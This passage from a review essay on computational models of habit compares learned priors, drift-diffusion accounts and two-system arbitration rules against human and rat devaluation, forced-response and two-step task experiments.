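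$$H\;\leftarrow\;H+\alpha_H\,(A-H)$$

If habit strength has a ceiling of 1, and the strengths of the other actions fall correspondingly as one rises, it is the same running average that Wu and Sims use as a prior, except that the learner keeps a separate average for each cue. A value-free habit and a context-specific prior can therefore be the same stored numbers. Gershman objects that the value-free model gives no reason for storing them, since looking up an expected reward should be as easy and is more useful. The information cost provides a reason, as long as recognising the cue takes little processing.

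The two accounts differ on the effect of further training. H levels off near its ceiling, much as people's ratings of their own habits do. A prior enters choice through its logarithm, and if a person takes the same action every time, the log odds of that action keep rising by about λ nats per repetition. On the prior account, then, a habit should withstand larger and larger devaluations as it gets older. The available evidence leans towards a plateau. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites earlier work in which extending training from a few days to several weeks did not markedly increase habitual behaviour. A prior would also level off if people always gave other actions a small probability.

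Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing control*, went furthest in treating habits as priors. In their model, the agent has a prior over whole courses of action in each context, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with evidence about which of them will lead to reward. Whichever is more definite has more influence on the result, so no separate mechanism is needed to choose between habit and goal. They tested the model on simulated agents.

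The agent learns its prior by counting its own choices. In *Everything is connected*, which uses a similar model to explain delusions, each course of action starts with some number of counts and gains one whenever the agent chooses it, whatever the outcome. Suppose two agents can either press or not press, and each presses 98 times. If the first began with one count for each action, its prior on pressing is now 99/100. If the second began with 100 counts for each, its prior is 198/298, or 0.66. In the devaluation example at β = 2, the first agent would go on pressing 93 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent, despite identical training. Schwöbel and colleagues call the corresponding parameter the habitual tendency and use it to explain why some individuals form habits more readily than others.

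Counting also slows change in a way that a fixed λ does not, because each new count matters less as the total grows. A driver who has turned left 1,000 times needs about 1,000 right turns to bring the prior back to even odds, compared with about 14 for a running average with λ = 0.05. Learning at that rate would be far too slow for someone who has just moved house, unless the move starts a new context with its own counts. Schwöbel and colleagues cite evidence that people break habits more easily after a change of context.

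| Account | What the learner stores | What strengthens it | Specific to a cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | Expected reward for each action | Reward | Yes |
| Gershman | How often the person takes each action overall | Repetition | No |
| Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig | A habit strength for each action | Repetition | Yes |
| Schwöbel and colleagues | Counts of past courses of action | Repetition | Yes, through the context |

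The prior accounts therefore agree with Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig that repetition trains a habit. Reward still matters in all of these accounts, because people mostly repeat rewarded actions, and this makes the effects of reward and repetition hard to separate. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in a book chapter that model-free learning was always an awkward model of habit, because psychologists from William James onwards have described habits as the product of repetition. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* adds that a process driven entirely by the value of outcomes can't explain behaviour that has become independent of those outcomes.

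Some data directly support a role for repetition. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports that people tended to repeat sequences of choices regardless of past reward, and that this weakened goal-directed control. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, habit strength increased with the number of repetitions. Some dopamine signals in mice also appear to track repeated actions rather than reward.

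Experiments on rats suggest that the strength of a habit depends on more than repetition. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, it comes for the first press after a certain time. Rats usually press faster on ratio schedules, but De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules make them less sensitive to devaluation, which is a sign of stronger habit.

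The prior account could explain this finding. An extra press brings food closer on a ratio schedule but usually earns nothing on an interval schedule, so devaluing the food lowers the value of each press more on the ratio schedule. With a prior of 0.99 and β = 2, a rat keeps pressing 93 per cent of the time if stopping is better by 1 unit of utility, but only 20 per cent of the time if stopping is better by 3. Nobody has measured these utilities in rats, so this shows only that the theory can accommodate the finding.

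The theory does better at explaining why rats that choose between two levers, each with its own food, remain goal-directed even after extensive training. Drummond and Niv suggest that each lever gets only half the practice, or that a choice between equally good levers calls for the more accurate planning system. If halved practice were the only reason, twice the training should produce the habit. If the rat learns a prior for the box, no amount of training should produce it, because each lever's share of the presses stays near one half. If one food becomes worse than the other by 1, then at β = 2 the rat should choose that food's lever 12 per cent of the time, whether it has had four sessions or forty.

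### Attempts to train habits in people

If repetition builds the prior, longer training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 people for three days to press keys for two snacks, each signalled by a different abstract image. They then let the participants eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

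De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time:

| Task | People | Training compared | Effect of longer training on habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | None detected |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No consistent effect |
| Pressing keys for points, then withholding some responses at speed | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | None, with moderate evidence against one |
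| Tricomi's snack task, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | None, with moderate evidence against one |
| Tricomi's snack task, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | None, with moderate evidence against one |

In the shock experiment, the researchers devalued one response by disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist. Responding fell by an average of 74 percentage points on that side and 2 points on the side that was still live. In the Amsterdam study, people with three days of training had pressed more than 11,000 times on average, and those with one day about 2,100 times. Both groups still cut back on the snack they had eaten.

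The instructions may explain part of the original result. Tricomi and colleagues told participants only on the first day that they need not press for food they no longer wanted. The group with one day of training took the test that day, and the other group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect that this difference in procedure is minor, but the original effect could reflect how recently people had heard the instruction.

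Larger training differences within a single session have not shown that more training strengthens habits. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found no effect of a fivefold increase in trials. In 2022, Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's snack task in several laboratories with a preregistered analysis, and again people cut back equally after short and long training. In an unplanned analysis, they found that most people in both groups had barely adjusted their pressing. They concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so further training makes no difference.

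Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed those data and found, as in their own experiment, that people whose liking for the reward had fallen less also changed their pressing less, perhaps because they still wanted it. But the correlation was only 0.20, and 0.28 in a similar study by Gera and colleagues, so the change in liking explains only a small part of the differences in how much people changed their pressing. The stronger argument against Pool and colleagues comes from the experiment in which Vázquez-Millán's group turned a reward into a loss of money. After three days of training, 40 of 52 people clearly adjusted their behaviour, compared with 31 of 55 after one day. If one day were enough to form a full habit, extra training should not have made people more flexible.

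### What the failures mean for a prior

These results challenge the theory, because a prior learned from repetition should have shifted during so much training. Suppose each cue has its own prior, which starts at even odds between responding and not responding, and every response counts as one choice. Suppose also that β is 2 at the test and that not responding is better by 1.

With λ = 0.05, the theory predicts that people in the shock experiment would keep responding to the harmless signal 14 per cent of the time after 2 trials and 57 per cent after 33. De Wit and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. With λ = 0.001, the gap shrinks to less than a percentage point, but the New York snack experiment should then have shown a gap. Its participants averaged about 950 presses per key in one day and 4,300 in three, which would give 36 and 95 per cent. For the effect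 to go undetected in both experiments, λ would have to be around 0.0001. The old prior would then take about 7,000 choices to lose half its weight, which is too slow for someone who flosses once a day to form the habit in two months.

The theory can be defended by supposing that people did not keep a separate prior for each cue. In the third of de Wit's experiments, the same people saw both briefly and extensively trained pictures in one session, and the left and right keys were correct equally often. A single prior for the whole task would have applied equally to both sets of pictures, so the amount of training should have made no difference, and no difference appeared. But a prior shared across the task can't be a habit that belongs to a cue, so this defence gives up the cue-specific priors that resembled habits.

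Another possibility is that β was high at the test. In the snack task, people pressed at their own pace and had time to consider whether they wanted the food. At β = 8 and λ = 0.001, the predicted effect of training is at most 5 percentage points in both experiments, too small to detect in groups of this size. But people should then hardly have responded for devalued outcomes at all, and in every experiment some did. With λ = 0.05, one day of the snack task would make the prior so strong that even at β = 8 people should have kept pressing for the devalued snack almost all the time, but both groups cut back. With λ = 0.001, incomplete devaluation could explain the remaining presses in the snack task. It is a less natural explanation for people who kept pressing a pedal after an experimenter had disconnected the electrode, although the average there may reflect a few people who carried on while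 most stopped.

Experiments that control the time to respond favour the β explanation. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people learned two sets of responses, practised one set more, and then switched between them. Those with the most practice were more biased towards the set they had practised more when they responded within about half a second to a second. By 2.5 to 3 seconds, this difference had largely disappeared. The devaluation table shows the same pattern if β rises with time. The gap between priors of 0.7 and 0.99 falls from 69 points at β = 2 to 3 points at β = 8.

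Response times support the same conclusion. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Luque and colleagues in which people slowed down when they had to replace a trained response that had lost its value. The slowing increased with training, though it appeared only under time pressure. The rejection sampler predicts this increase. In the lever example at β = 2, devaluation raises the average number of draws from 1.4 to 2.5 with a prior of 0.7, and from 1.0 to 6.9 with a prior of 0.99.

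However, time pressure does not always reveal an effect of training. After the Amsterdam snack task, de Wit and colleagues showed each image for only 0.8 seconds and asked people to respond only for their preferred snack. Out of 27 chances each, people pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and training had no significant effect. They had chosen the snack beforehand and had only two images to tell apart, so 0.8 seconds may have been enough time.

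Longer training in everyday settings may produce habits that persist even when people are tested without time pressure. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits with an app that people used outside the laboratory, which allowed practice to be spread over a longer period. However, the participants who engaged most with the task tended to stay goal-directed. On the learned-prior account, these participants may have deliberated with a higher β.

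So far, laboratory training has reliably given people only a bias that fades within about three seconds of thinking time. This is closer to a learned prior than to a habit in the strict sense, which extra thinking time should not weaken. But the same fading would occur if a separate habit system prepared the old response and a slower, deliberate system then suppressed it. Researchers have to look at what happens within those three seconds to tell the two explanations apart.

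## Does a habit act before deliberation starts or during it?

In the learned-prior theory, a habit's influence on the choice fades with thinking time because the prior only sets where deliberation starts, and utility outweighs it as deliberation continues. But a habit could also keep biasing the choice throughout deliberation. Response times should differ between these two cases.

### From log-odds to a drift

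In the free-energy formula, the posterior probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times exp(β × utility). With only two actions, A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=\ln\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}+\beta\,\big[U(A)-U(B)\big]$$

The left side is the log-odds on A, which is zero when the two actions are equally likely. Suppose β grows in proportion to the time t spent deliberating, so that β = kt. The log-odds then start at their value under the prior and change linearly with time, with slope k[U(A) − U(B)].

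For example, suppose the prior probability of the habitual action A is 0.9, B is better by 1, and β grows by 5 per second. The log-odds on A start at 2.2 and reach zero after 0.44 seconds, so someone who has to act before then will probably choose A, and someone with more time will probably choose B. With a prior of 0.99, the log-odds start at 4.6 and take 0.92 seconds to reach zero.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices between two options, has the same two parts. Noisy evidence starts between two boundaries and drifts towards one of them at an average speed called the drift rate. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary. The starting point is expressed as a fraction of the distance from B's boundary to A's, so 0.5 is neutral. With no drift, the chance of ending at A's boundary is exactly this fraction, so a start of 0.9 reproduces a prior of 0.9. With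 a neutral start, the log-odds of the choice are proportional to the drift rate. When a biased start and a drift occur together, the two models agree only roughly. At β = 2, the formula gives B a probability of 45 per cent in the example, while a diffusion with the matching start and drift gives it 34 per cent.

The diffusion model also explains why habitual errors are quick and corrections are slow, which the rejection sampler could not. Evidence that starts near A's boundary reaches it sooner. The sampler needed a lower β that evening to produce the driver's wrong turn. If β instead grows during each decision, every quick choice is made at low β.

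If a habit acts only through the prior, practice should therefore shift the starting point without changing the drift. The steady growth of β is an assumption, and in Ortega and Stocker's puzzles β seemed to grow with the logarithm of time. If so, the drift would slow during a decision, but the prior would still enter only at the start.

In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang and colleagues assign the roles the same way but don't use relative entropy. Habits raise an action's starting point, while goals influence the drift because people think more often about the consequences that matter most to them. The simulated learners became insensitive to devaluation, as overtrained rats do, even though the model has no process that arbitrates between habit and goal. Zhang and colleagues did not fit the model to human data.

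Timokhov, Fluhr and colleagues (2025), in *Drift Rate Reflects Value, Response Bias Reflects Habit*, did so with a simpler diffusion model and data from 213 people. Over five days, participants chose between pairs of shapes worth 1 to 9 points, with 0.8 seconds for each choice. Some shapes usually appeared next to less valuable ones, so people chose them often. Others were worth just as much but usually appeared next to more valuable ones, so people seldom chose them. In the later test, any two shapes could appear together.

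In the best-fitting model, the difference in value set the drift and the difference in past choice frequency set the starting point. On a score that penalises complexity, this model did 519 points better than one with value alone and 5,831 points better than one with the roles reversed. The second margin is so large partly because reversing the roles removes value from the drift, where it has most of its effect. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has both value and frequency in the drift, but none of the seven models did. The results therefore show that past frequency matters in addition to value, but not that it affects only the starting point.

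### Forcing a response at a set time

Another approach is to cut deliberation short at a chosen moment and see what people do. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) did this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, participants needed 44 trials on average to master the new rule, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so by this measure four days of practice had not formed a habit.

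Participants then heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone, so their preparation time varied. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they guessed. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they pressed the old key for a swapped letter more often than chance. With more time, these errors fell towards zero and correct responses replaced them. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, old-key errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points.

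The habit appears only in this window because people must recognise a letter before they can act on the habit tied to it, and soon afterwards they are ready to apply the new rule. In the learned-prior theory, recognising the letter activates a prior specific to that letter, which dominates until deliberation outweighs it. "Before deliberation" must therefore mean after recognising the cue but before utility has had much effect. Participants who had not yet recognised the letter could act only on a prior for the whole task, which was even across the four keys because they had used them equally often.

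The rise and fall of old-key errors also counts against the simplest version of the alternative, in which a habit adds a constant amount to the drift. From a neutral start, a constant drift moves choices in one direction, so old-key presses could become more or less common with time but could not rise above chance and then fall towards zero.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the window with a model in which no evidence accumulates, so the habit cannot give the evidence a head start. The old response becomes ready at one random time and the new response at another, usually later. Once the new response is ready, it replaces the old one, and the person makes whichever response is ready when the tone sounds. After four days of practice, this model described 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit. After minimal practice, the model without a habit was better for 21 of them.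 They did not compare their model with a diffusion model, so its good fit does not rule out a prior.

More practice could distinguish the two explanations. A second group of 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. If each letter has its own prior, a running average with λ = 0.001, the log-odds of the old key against the newly correct one would be about 2.1 after four days and 6.4 after 20, so overcoming them should take about three times as long after 20 days. But correct responses to swapped letters came 155 milliseconds later than correct responses to unchanged letters after four days, and 156 milliseconds later after 20.

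Old-key errors became 10 percentage points more common in the early part of the window. Hardwick and colleagues attribute this to the old response becoming ready sooner, and their model predicted the increase once they adjusted it for people's faster responses. The learned-prior theory can explain the constant delay if the prior had levelled off within four days, but not if it keeps growing with every repetition.

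Other data fit a growing prior better. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues in which overtrained people took longer to produce the correct new response than people with minimal training. A stronger prior would cause such a delay, but in Hardwick and colleagues' model the old response does not affect when the new one becomes ready.

It is also unclear whether the window reveals habits in the strict sense. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training and then different tests, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. For 28 people, the researchers swapped the responses to some of the pictures. Old responses were 28 percentage points less common at the longest preparation time than at the shortest, which confirms the earlier finding.

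The other 29 people learned that one outcome had lost its value and that they should withhold the responses that led to it. Even with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, they withheld the response on about 83 per cent of these trials. Rafei and colleagues also calculated a habit index that corrects for a general reluctance to respond. The index fell by 0.41 with more time in the swapping test, but by only 0.06 in the devaluation test.

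Someone with a strong prior for responding should respond most when there is least time to think. These participants may have made withholding their new default for the test, since they also failed to respond on about a fifth of the short trials in which the outcome was still valuable. Rafei and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith in which extra practice made responses harder to withhold only when the associations came from outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. There is therefore much better evidence that practice biases *which* response people prepare than that it makes them respond regardless of the response's value.

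### When the habit helps and when it hurts

In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tested whether habit affects the starting point of a decision, its drift, or both. Sixty people pressed one of four keys to match boxes that lit up on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. They completed 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days. In half the blocks, the boxes lit up in a repeating 12-step sequence, which the researchers did not mention. Participants responded about 10 milliseconds faster in these blocks and made slightly fewer errors.

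On 15 per cent of trials, two boxes lit up and participants chose between them. One box earned a point 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and participants knew which locations were better. In the sequence blocks, one of the two boxes was always the next step in the sequence. This was the better box on congruent trials and the worse one on incongruent trials. Participants chose the better box most often on congruent trials, less often in random blocks, and least often on incongruent trials.

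Wagner and colleagues fitted six models to these choices. Three of them included a habit strength for each key, which was how often the person had pressed that key after the same two previous presses, as a proportion. This is in effect a context-specific prior, learned by counting. On a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better, the models with habit strength averaged 43,330 and those without it averaged 44,306. However, all three add the difference in habit strength directly to the log-odds, and they did not test a version that uses the logarithm of the prior, as the free-energy formula does.

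In the best model, the habit's influence changed when it conflicted with reward. Data from 30 participants favoured this model over one with a constant influence, data from seven favoured the constant influence, and data from the other 23 were inconclusive. Across the whole group, the two models' scores differed by 247 points, less than the standard error of either score. The participants who adjusted their habits were also less influenced by reward on the second day, which is odd if they were suppressing the habit to earn more.

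The drift-diffusion results compare each kind of trial with choices in the random blocks. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the better box.

| | Start, congruent | Start, incongruent | Drift, congruent | Drift, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted if the habit sets the start** | Up | Down | No change | No change |
| **Predicted if the habit adds to the drift** | No change | No change | Up | Down |
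| **Found on the second day** | +0.07 | +0.009 (not significant) | +0.12 (barely significant) | −0.39 |

The pure prior account fits the congruent trials well but not the incongruent ones. A prior that favours the next key in the sequence should shift the starting point towards the worse box on incongruent trials about as much as towards the better box on congruent trials. Instead, the starting point hardly moved on incongruent trials, and the drift rate fell.

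Wagner and colleagues suggest that people who have learned the sequence control the habit in two ways. They can tell which box comes next, and so whether the habit is about to help. They let the habit prepare the response when it will help, and otherwise deal with the conflict after the boxes light up. This may be right, but it requires more than a fixed prior. In the free-energy formula, the prior's logarithm always has the same weight, so something else would have to reduce the prior's influence when it is unhelpful. The theory was attractive partly because it didn't need a separate control mechanism like this.

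A defender of the theory could reply that people have a separate prior for trials with two boxes. Each participant had about 250 congruent and 250 incongruent trials and usually chose the better box. A prior learned from those choices would favour the better box and could cancel the effect of the sequence. But that prior should also have moved the starting point towards the better box in the random blocks, where the starting point was slightly closer to the worse box.

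The response times are also a problem for the suppression account. Congruent choices were about 17 milliseconds faster than incongruent ones and 20 milliseconds faster than choices in random blocks. Incongruent choices must therefore have been about 3 milliseconds faster than random ones, although Wagner and colleagues describe them as slower. A lower drift alone would have made them slower. Participants may have saved time by expecting one of the boxes, as they did on trials with a single box. This could have hidden a delay caused by the conflict, and could also have distorted the estimates of start and drift.

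### How a habit could change the drift

If a habit consists of stored model-free values, those values could contribute to the drift like any other estimate of reward. A prior could also gain weight during a decision. Someone who has deliberated for a while without a clear result is probably facing a hard choice, so it makes sense to rely more on what usually works. Wagner and colleagues cite a perceptual experiment by Hanks and colleagues in which the weight of prior probability depended on the time already spent. Studies of perception disagree about whether prior information changes only the starting point or also the drift.

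In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) put the habit entirely in the drift. They combined active inference with a drift-diffusion model and fitted it to 23 people who made two choices in a row. The first choice usually led to one of two second choices, each with its own changing chances of a reward. They treated a tendency to repeat the previous first choice as the habit and added it to the value of the options. They fixed the starting point at 0.5 because the symbols switched sides at random. This is a good reason to rule out a starting bias towards the left or right, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards a particular symbol, which could begin once the person has seen where the symbols are.

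The model predicts slower responses when the two options are closer in value. This held for the second choice, where the model has no habit, but hardly at all for the first, where it has one. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues attribute the weak first-choice effect to the design, which gave participants more than three seconds between trials to decide on their next first choice. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves no evidence that habit affects the drift. The results don't favour a habit that affects the starting point either, because none of the models included one.

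A fixed prior could also affect the drift by determining which options a person considers. Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, simulate a decision-maker who deliberates as follows:

1. Draw a course of action from the prior for the current context.
2. Evaluate how likely it is to lead to reward. If it is at least as good as the current candidate, it becomes the new candidate. If it is worse, it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the two evaluations.
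3. Add one to the count for whichever candidate is now in place. Stop when the counts give a sufficiently certain estimate of the posterior policy, and carry out the last candidate.

Response time is a constant plus a fixed time per draw. The choice mostly follows the prior if the decision-maker stops early, and follows the posterior policy more closely the longer they continue. In the example with a prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, B is better by 1 and β = 2. The first draw gives B 10 per cent of the time. The current candidate is B 35 per cent of the time five draws after the first and 42 per cent of the time ten draws after the first, approaching the 45 per cent given by the free-energy formula.

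The prior also affects how quickly this change happens. At β = 5, each draw removes 90 per cent of the remaining distance to the posterior policy if the prior probability of the better action is 0.9, and 50 per cent if it is 0.5. If it is 0.1, each draw removes only 11 per cent, because the better action is seldom drawn. A diffusion model fitted to such choices could show both a shifted starting point and a changed drift rate, although the prior never changed.

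The lower drift on Wagner and colleagues' incongruent trials therefore refutes only the version of a fixed prior in which β grows at the same speed whatever the prior is. But the sampler also predicts that on those trials the starting point will be closer to the worse box and choices will be clearly slower than in the random blocks, and neither effect appeared.

In simulations by Schwöbel and colleagues, the model reproduced a well-known result from the flanker task, in which people respond to a symbol surrounded by distracting ones. When the distractors call for the wrong response, people's fastest responses are wrong more often than chance. In another simulation, the model made the same choices when it had a prior but no information about reward as when it had information about reward but a prior that favored no option. Response times varied much more in the second case. Response times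 could therefore distinguish habit from deliberation even when the choices are the same, though nobody has yet fitted this model to individual people's data.

### Separating an early pull from a lasting one

Choices between equally valuable options are the most informative. If a habit only shifts the starting point, people should favour the familiar option mainly in their fast choices. In slow choices, the evidence has fluctuated between the boundaries for so long that the starting point no longer matters, and people should choose the two options nearly equally often. If the habit adds to the drift, people should favour the familiar option as much in slow choices as in fast ones.

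Timokhov and colleagues' data contain about 7,500 choices between equally valuable shapes, which would be enough for a first look. The experiment's tight deadline is a drawback, because people seem to settle for less evidence as time runs out, which moves the boundaries closer together. A habit in the drift would then also have less influence on late choices. An experiment with a looser deadline would give a clearer answer.

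Changing the stakes would also help. In the formula, doubling the difference in utility doubles the slope and leaves the start unchanged, so the old and new responses should become equally likely in half the time. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) used forced responses in two experiments where a habitual response conflicted with the correct one, and found that reward shortened the time people needed to prepare the correct one. The direction of this effect agrees with the formula, but testing whether the time falls in proportion would require several sizes of reward.

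Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that a raised starting point is mathematically equivalent to accumulation that begins earlier for the habitual action. Response times therefore can't distinguish a prior that was in place before the decision began from a habit that acts only briefly at its start.

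## Do separate habitual and goal-directed systems explain choices better?

In Daw and colleagues' model, the habit system's stored values and the planner's computed values can favour different actions at the same time. A two-system account therefore needs an arbitration rule to set how much control each system gets, but it can explain some behaviour that is hard to explain with a single prior.

Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. After the rats had eaten their fill, they went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The first action was habitual and the second was goal-directed. Both actions now led to unwanted food, and the rats had presumably practised them about equally. With equal priors and one β, devaluation should have weakened both by about the same amount.

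The learned-prior theory can explain the difference if rats are worse at working out the utility of an action that is further from the food. But this account reuses most of the two-system explanation, and the evidence on distance is weak. Daw and colleagues point out that in a similar experiment with a lever and a food tray, the difference was significant only after pooling several groups of rats. Brain lesions are stronger evidence for two systems, because damage to different regions can remove either habitual or goal-directed control and spare the other.

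### Three rules for dividing control

The rule that Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 compares the precision of the two systems' estimates:

1. For each action, the planner and the store of values each produce a probability distribution over the action's value.
2. The decision-maker uses the mean of whichever distribution has the smaller variance.
3. The softmax rule turns these means into choice probabilities.

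In symbols, with MB for the model-based planner and MF for the model-free store,

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\bar Q_{MB}(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2_{MB}(s,a)<\sigma^2_{MF}(s,a)\\ \bar Q_{MF}(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more precise because it makes better use of each observation. Stored values catch up with practice. Each step of the planner's search also adds some computational noise to its estimates. In the simulations, stored values therefore ended up more precise for the lever press, which takes an extra step of search, but not for entering the food tray. When the simulated animal had two actions that led to two foods, it had too little experience of each for the stored values to become more precise than the planner's estimates.

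Suppose that after long training the stored value of pressing is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The food then becomes worthless, and the planner computes a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule uses 0.9, and the rat keeps pressing. The stored value is precise but wrong, because devaluation changes neither its mean nor its variance. Daw and colleagues also mention a softer version that averages the two values, weighted by their precision, which would give 0.72.

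Raising the stakes doesn't change which system this rule chooses, because multiplying every reward by five multiplies both variances by 25. The rule also doesn't save time, because the planner has to finish before the decision-maker can compare variances. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) make this criticism in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Rats in a maze often stop at a junction and look towards one arm and then the other, but they do this less after long training, which suggests they have stopped planning.

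Keramati and colleagues instead have the decision-maker consult the stored values first and plan only when better information is worth the delay. They assume that planning reveals an action's true value. That information has a benefit only if it would change the choice. Call the action with the highest stored mean the favourite. Learning that its true value is q helps if q is below the runner-up's mean, and the gain is the difference. Learning another action's true value helps only if it is above the favourite's mean. Averaging the gain over the stored distribution gives the value of perfect information, or VPI. The decision-maker plans when

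$$\mathrm{VPI}(s,a)>\bar R\,\tau$$

where τ is the time needed to evaluate one action and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time. The right-hand side is the reward that the decision-maker could expect to earn elsewhere during the delay.

Suppose that evaluating an action takes half a second and the average reward is 0.1 per second, so planning forgoes 0.05 in reward. Early in training, the stored means of two actions might differ by 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.5. If the distributions are normal, the value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.12, which exceeds 0.05, so planning is worthwhile. After more training, the means might differ by 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.25. The VPI is then 0.002, so the decision-maker acts on the stored values.

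In the simulations, devaluation after 40 training trials immediately cut the probability of pressing to 50 per cent, the same as for the alternative action. After 240 trials, devaluation made little difference at first. The model also reproduces Pessiglione and colleagues' finding that people reacted more slowly while working out which responses earned money, both at the start and after a change of rule. It accounts less well for the effect of the number of options, because it predicts that unpractised people's reaction times rise linearly as options are added, whereas Hick found that they rise logarithmically.

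If two actions are equally good, their stored distributions keep overlapping and the VPI stays high. With equal means and standard deviations of 0.25, the VPI is 0.10, so planning continues however long the training lasts. If one action is clearly better, choice becomes habitual. The 2005 rule predicts continued planning in both cases because it doesn't take into account how an action compares with the alternatives. A learned prior leads to the same predictions as Keramati and colleagues' model. The prior stays near one half when the levers are equally good, but becomes strong when one lever is clearly better and gets nearly all the presses. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment in which one lever was better than the other.

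Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that people compare the systems by their results. The decision-maker tracks the average reward that each system earns in the present task and subtracts a mental cost from the planner's average. Write r for these averages, c for the cost of planning and m for the stakes, with m = 1 for ordinary trials. The planner then has the advantage when

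$$m\,(r_{MB}-r_{MF})>c$$

If planning earns an extra 0.2 points per trial and its cost is equivalent to 0.5 points, it isn't worthwhile at ordinary stakes, but it becomes worthwhile when the stakes are more than 2.5 times as high. If planning earns no extra points, it isn't worthwhile at any stakes. More training favours habit if stored values improve and the planner's advantage shrinks.

This rule also addresses the old regress problem, that deciding how much to think itself takes thought. Kool and colleagues object that calculating a VPI is itself demanding, though Keramati and colleagues had argued that a simple formula gives the VPI in much less time than planning takes. Learned averages would not require that formula. Boureau and colleagues suggest an even rougher guide, which takes controllability (how much better the best action is than one chosen at random) and subtracts the average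 reward rate.

| Rule | The planner takes control when | More training | Five times the reward on one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, 2005 | Its estimate has the smaller variance | Towards habit, for simple tasks and distant rewards | No change |
| Keramati and colleagues | The VPI exceeds the reward lost by waiting | Towards habit, unless the options are about equally good | No change, unless the person rescales the stored values |
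| Kool and colleagues | Its extra reward exceeds its mental cost | Towards habit, if its extra reward shrinks | More planning, but only where planning earns more |

### The two-step task

Most of the human evidence for two systems comes from a task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave to 17 people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Later versions add a story about space travel, which makes the task easier to follow. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet 30 per cent of the time, and ship B's odds are the reverse. On arrival, the participant chooses one of two aliens, which may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

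Suppose a participant takes ship A, lands on the purple planet, which that ship reaches only 30% of the time, and wins a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take ship A again because choosing it led to a reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the alien on the purple planet and works out which ship is more likely to go back there. If it had estimated a 0.5 chance of reward from every alien and the win raises this one to 0.6, ship A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and ship B is worth 0.57, so the model-based learner switches to B.

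After a loss on the purple planet, the model-free learner instead avoids A, while the model-based learner tends to stay with A because it seldom leads to that planet. Both learners respond to wins and losses in the same way after a common flight, so only their choices after rare flights distinguish them.

The 17 participants showed signs of both model-free learning and planning over 201 trials. They were more likely to repeat a ship after a win, whatever the type of flight (p < 10⁻⁸), as model-free learning predicts. The type of flight also changed the effect of a win (p < 0.00005), as planning predicts. The reward effect was reliably positive in 14 participants and the planning effect in 10; seven showed both. When the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones.

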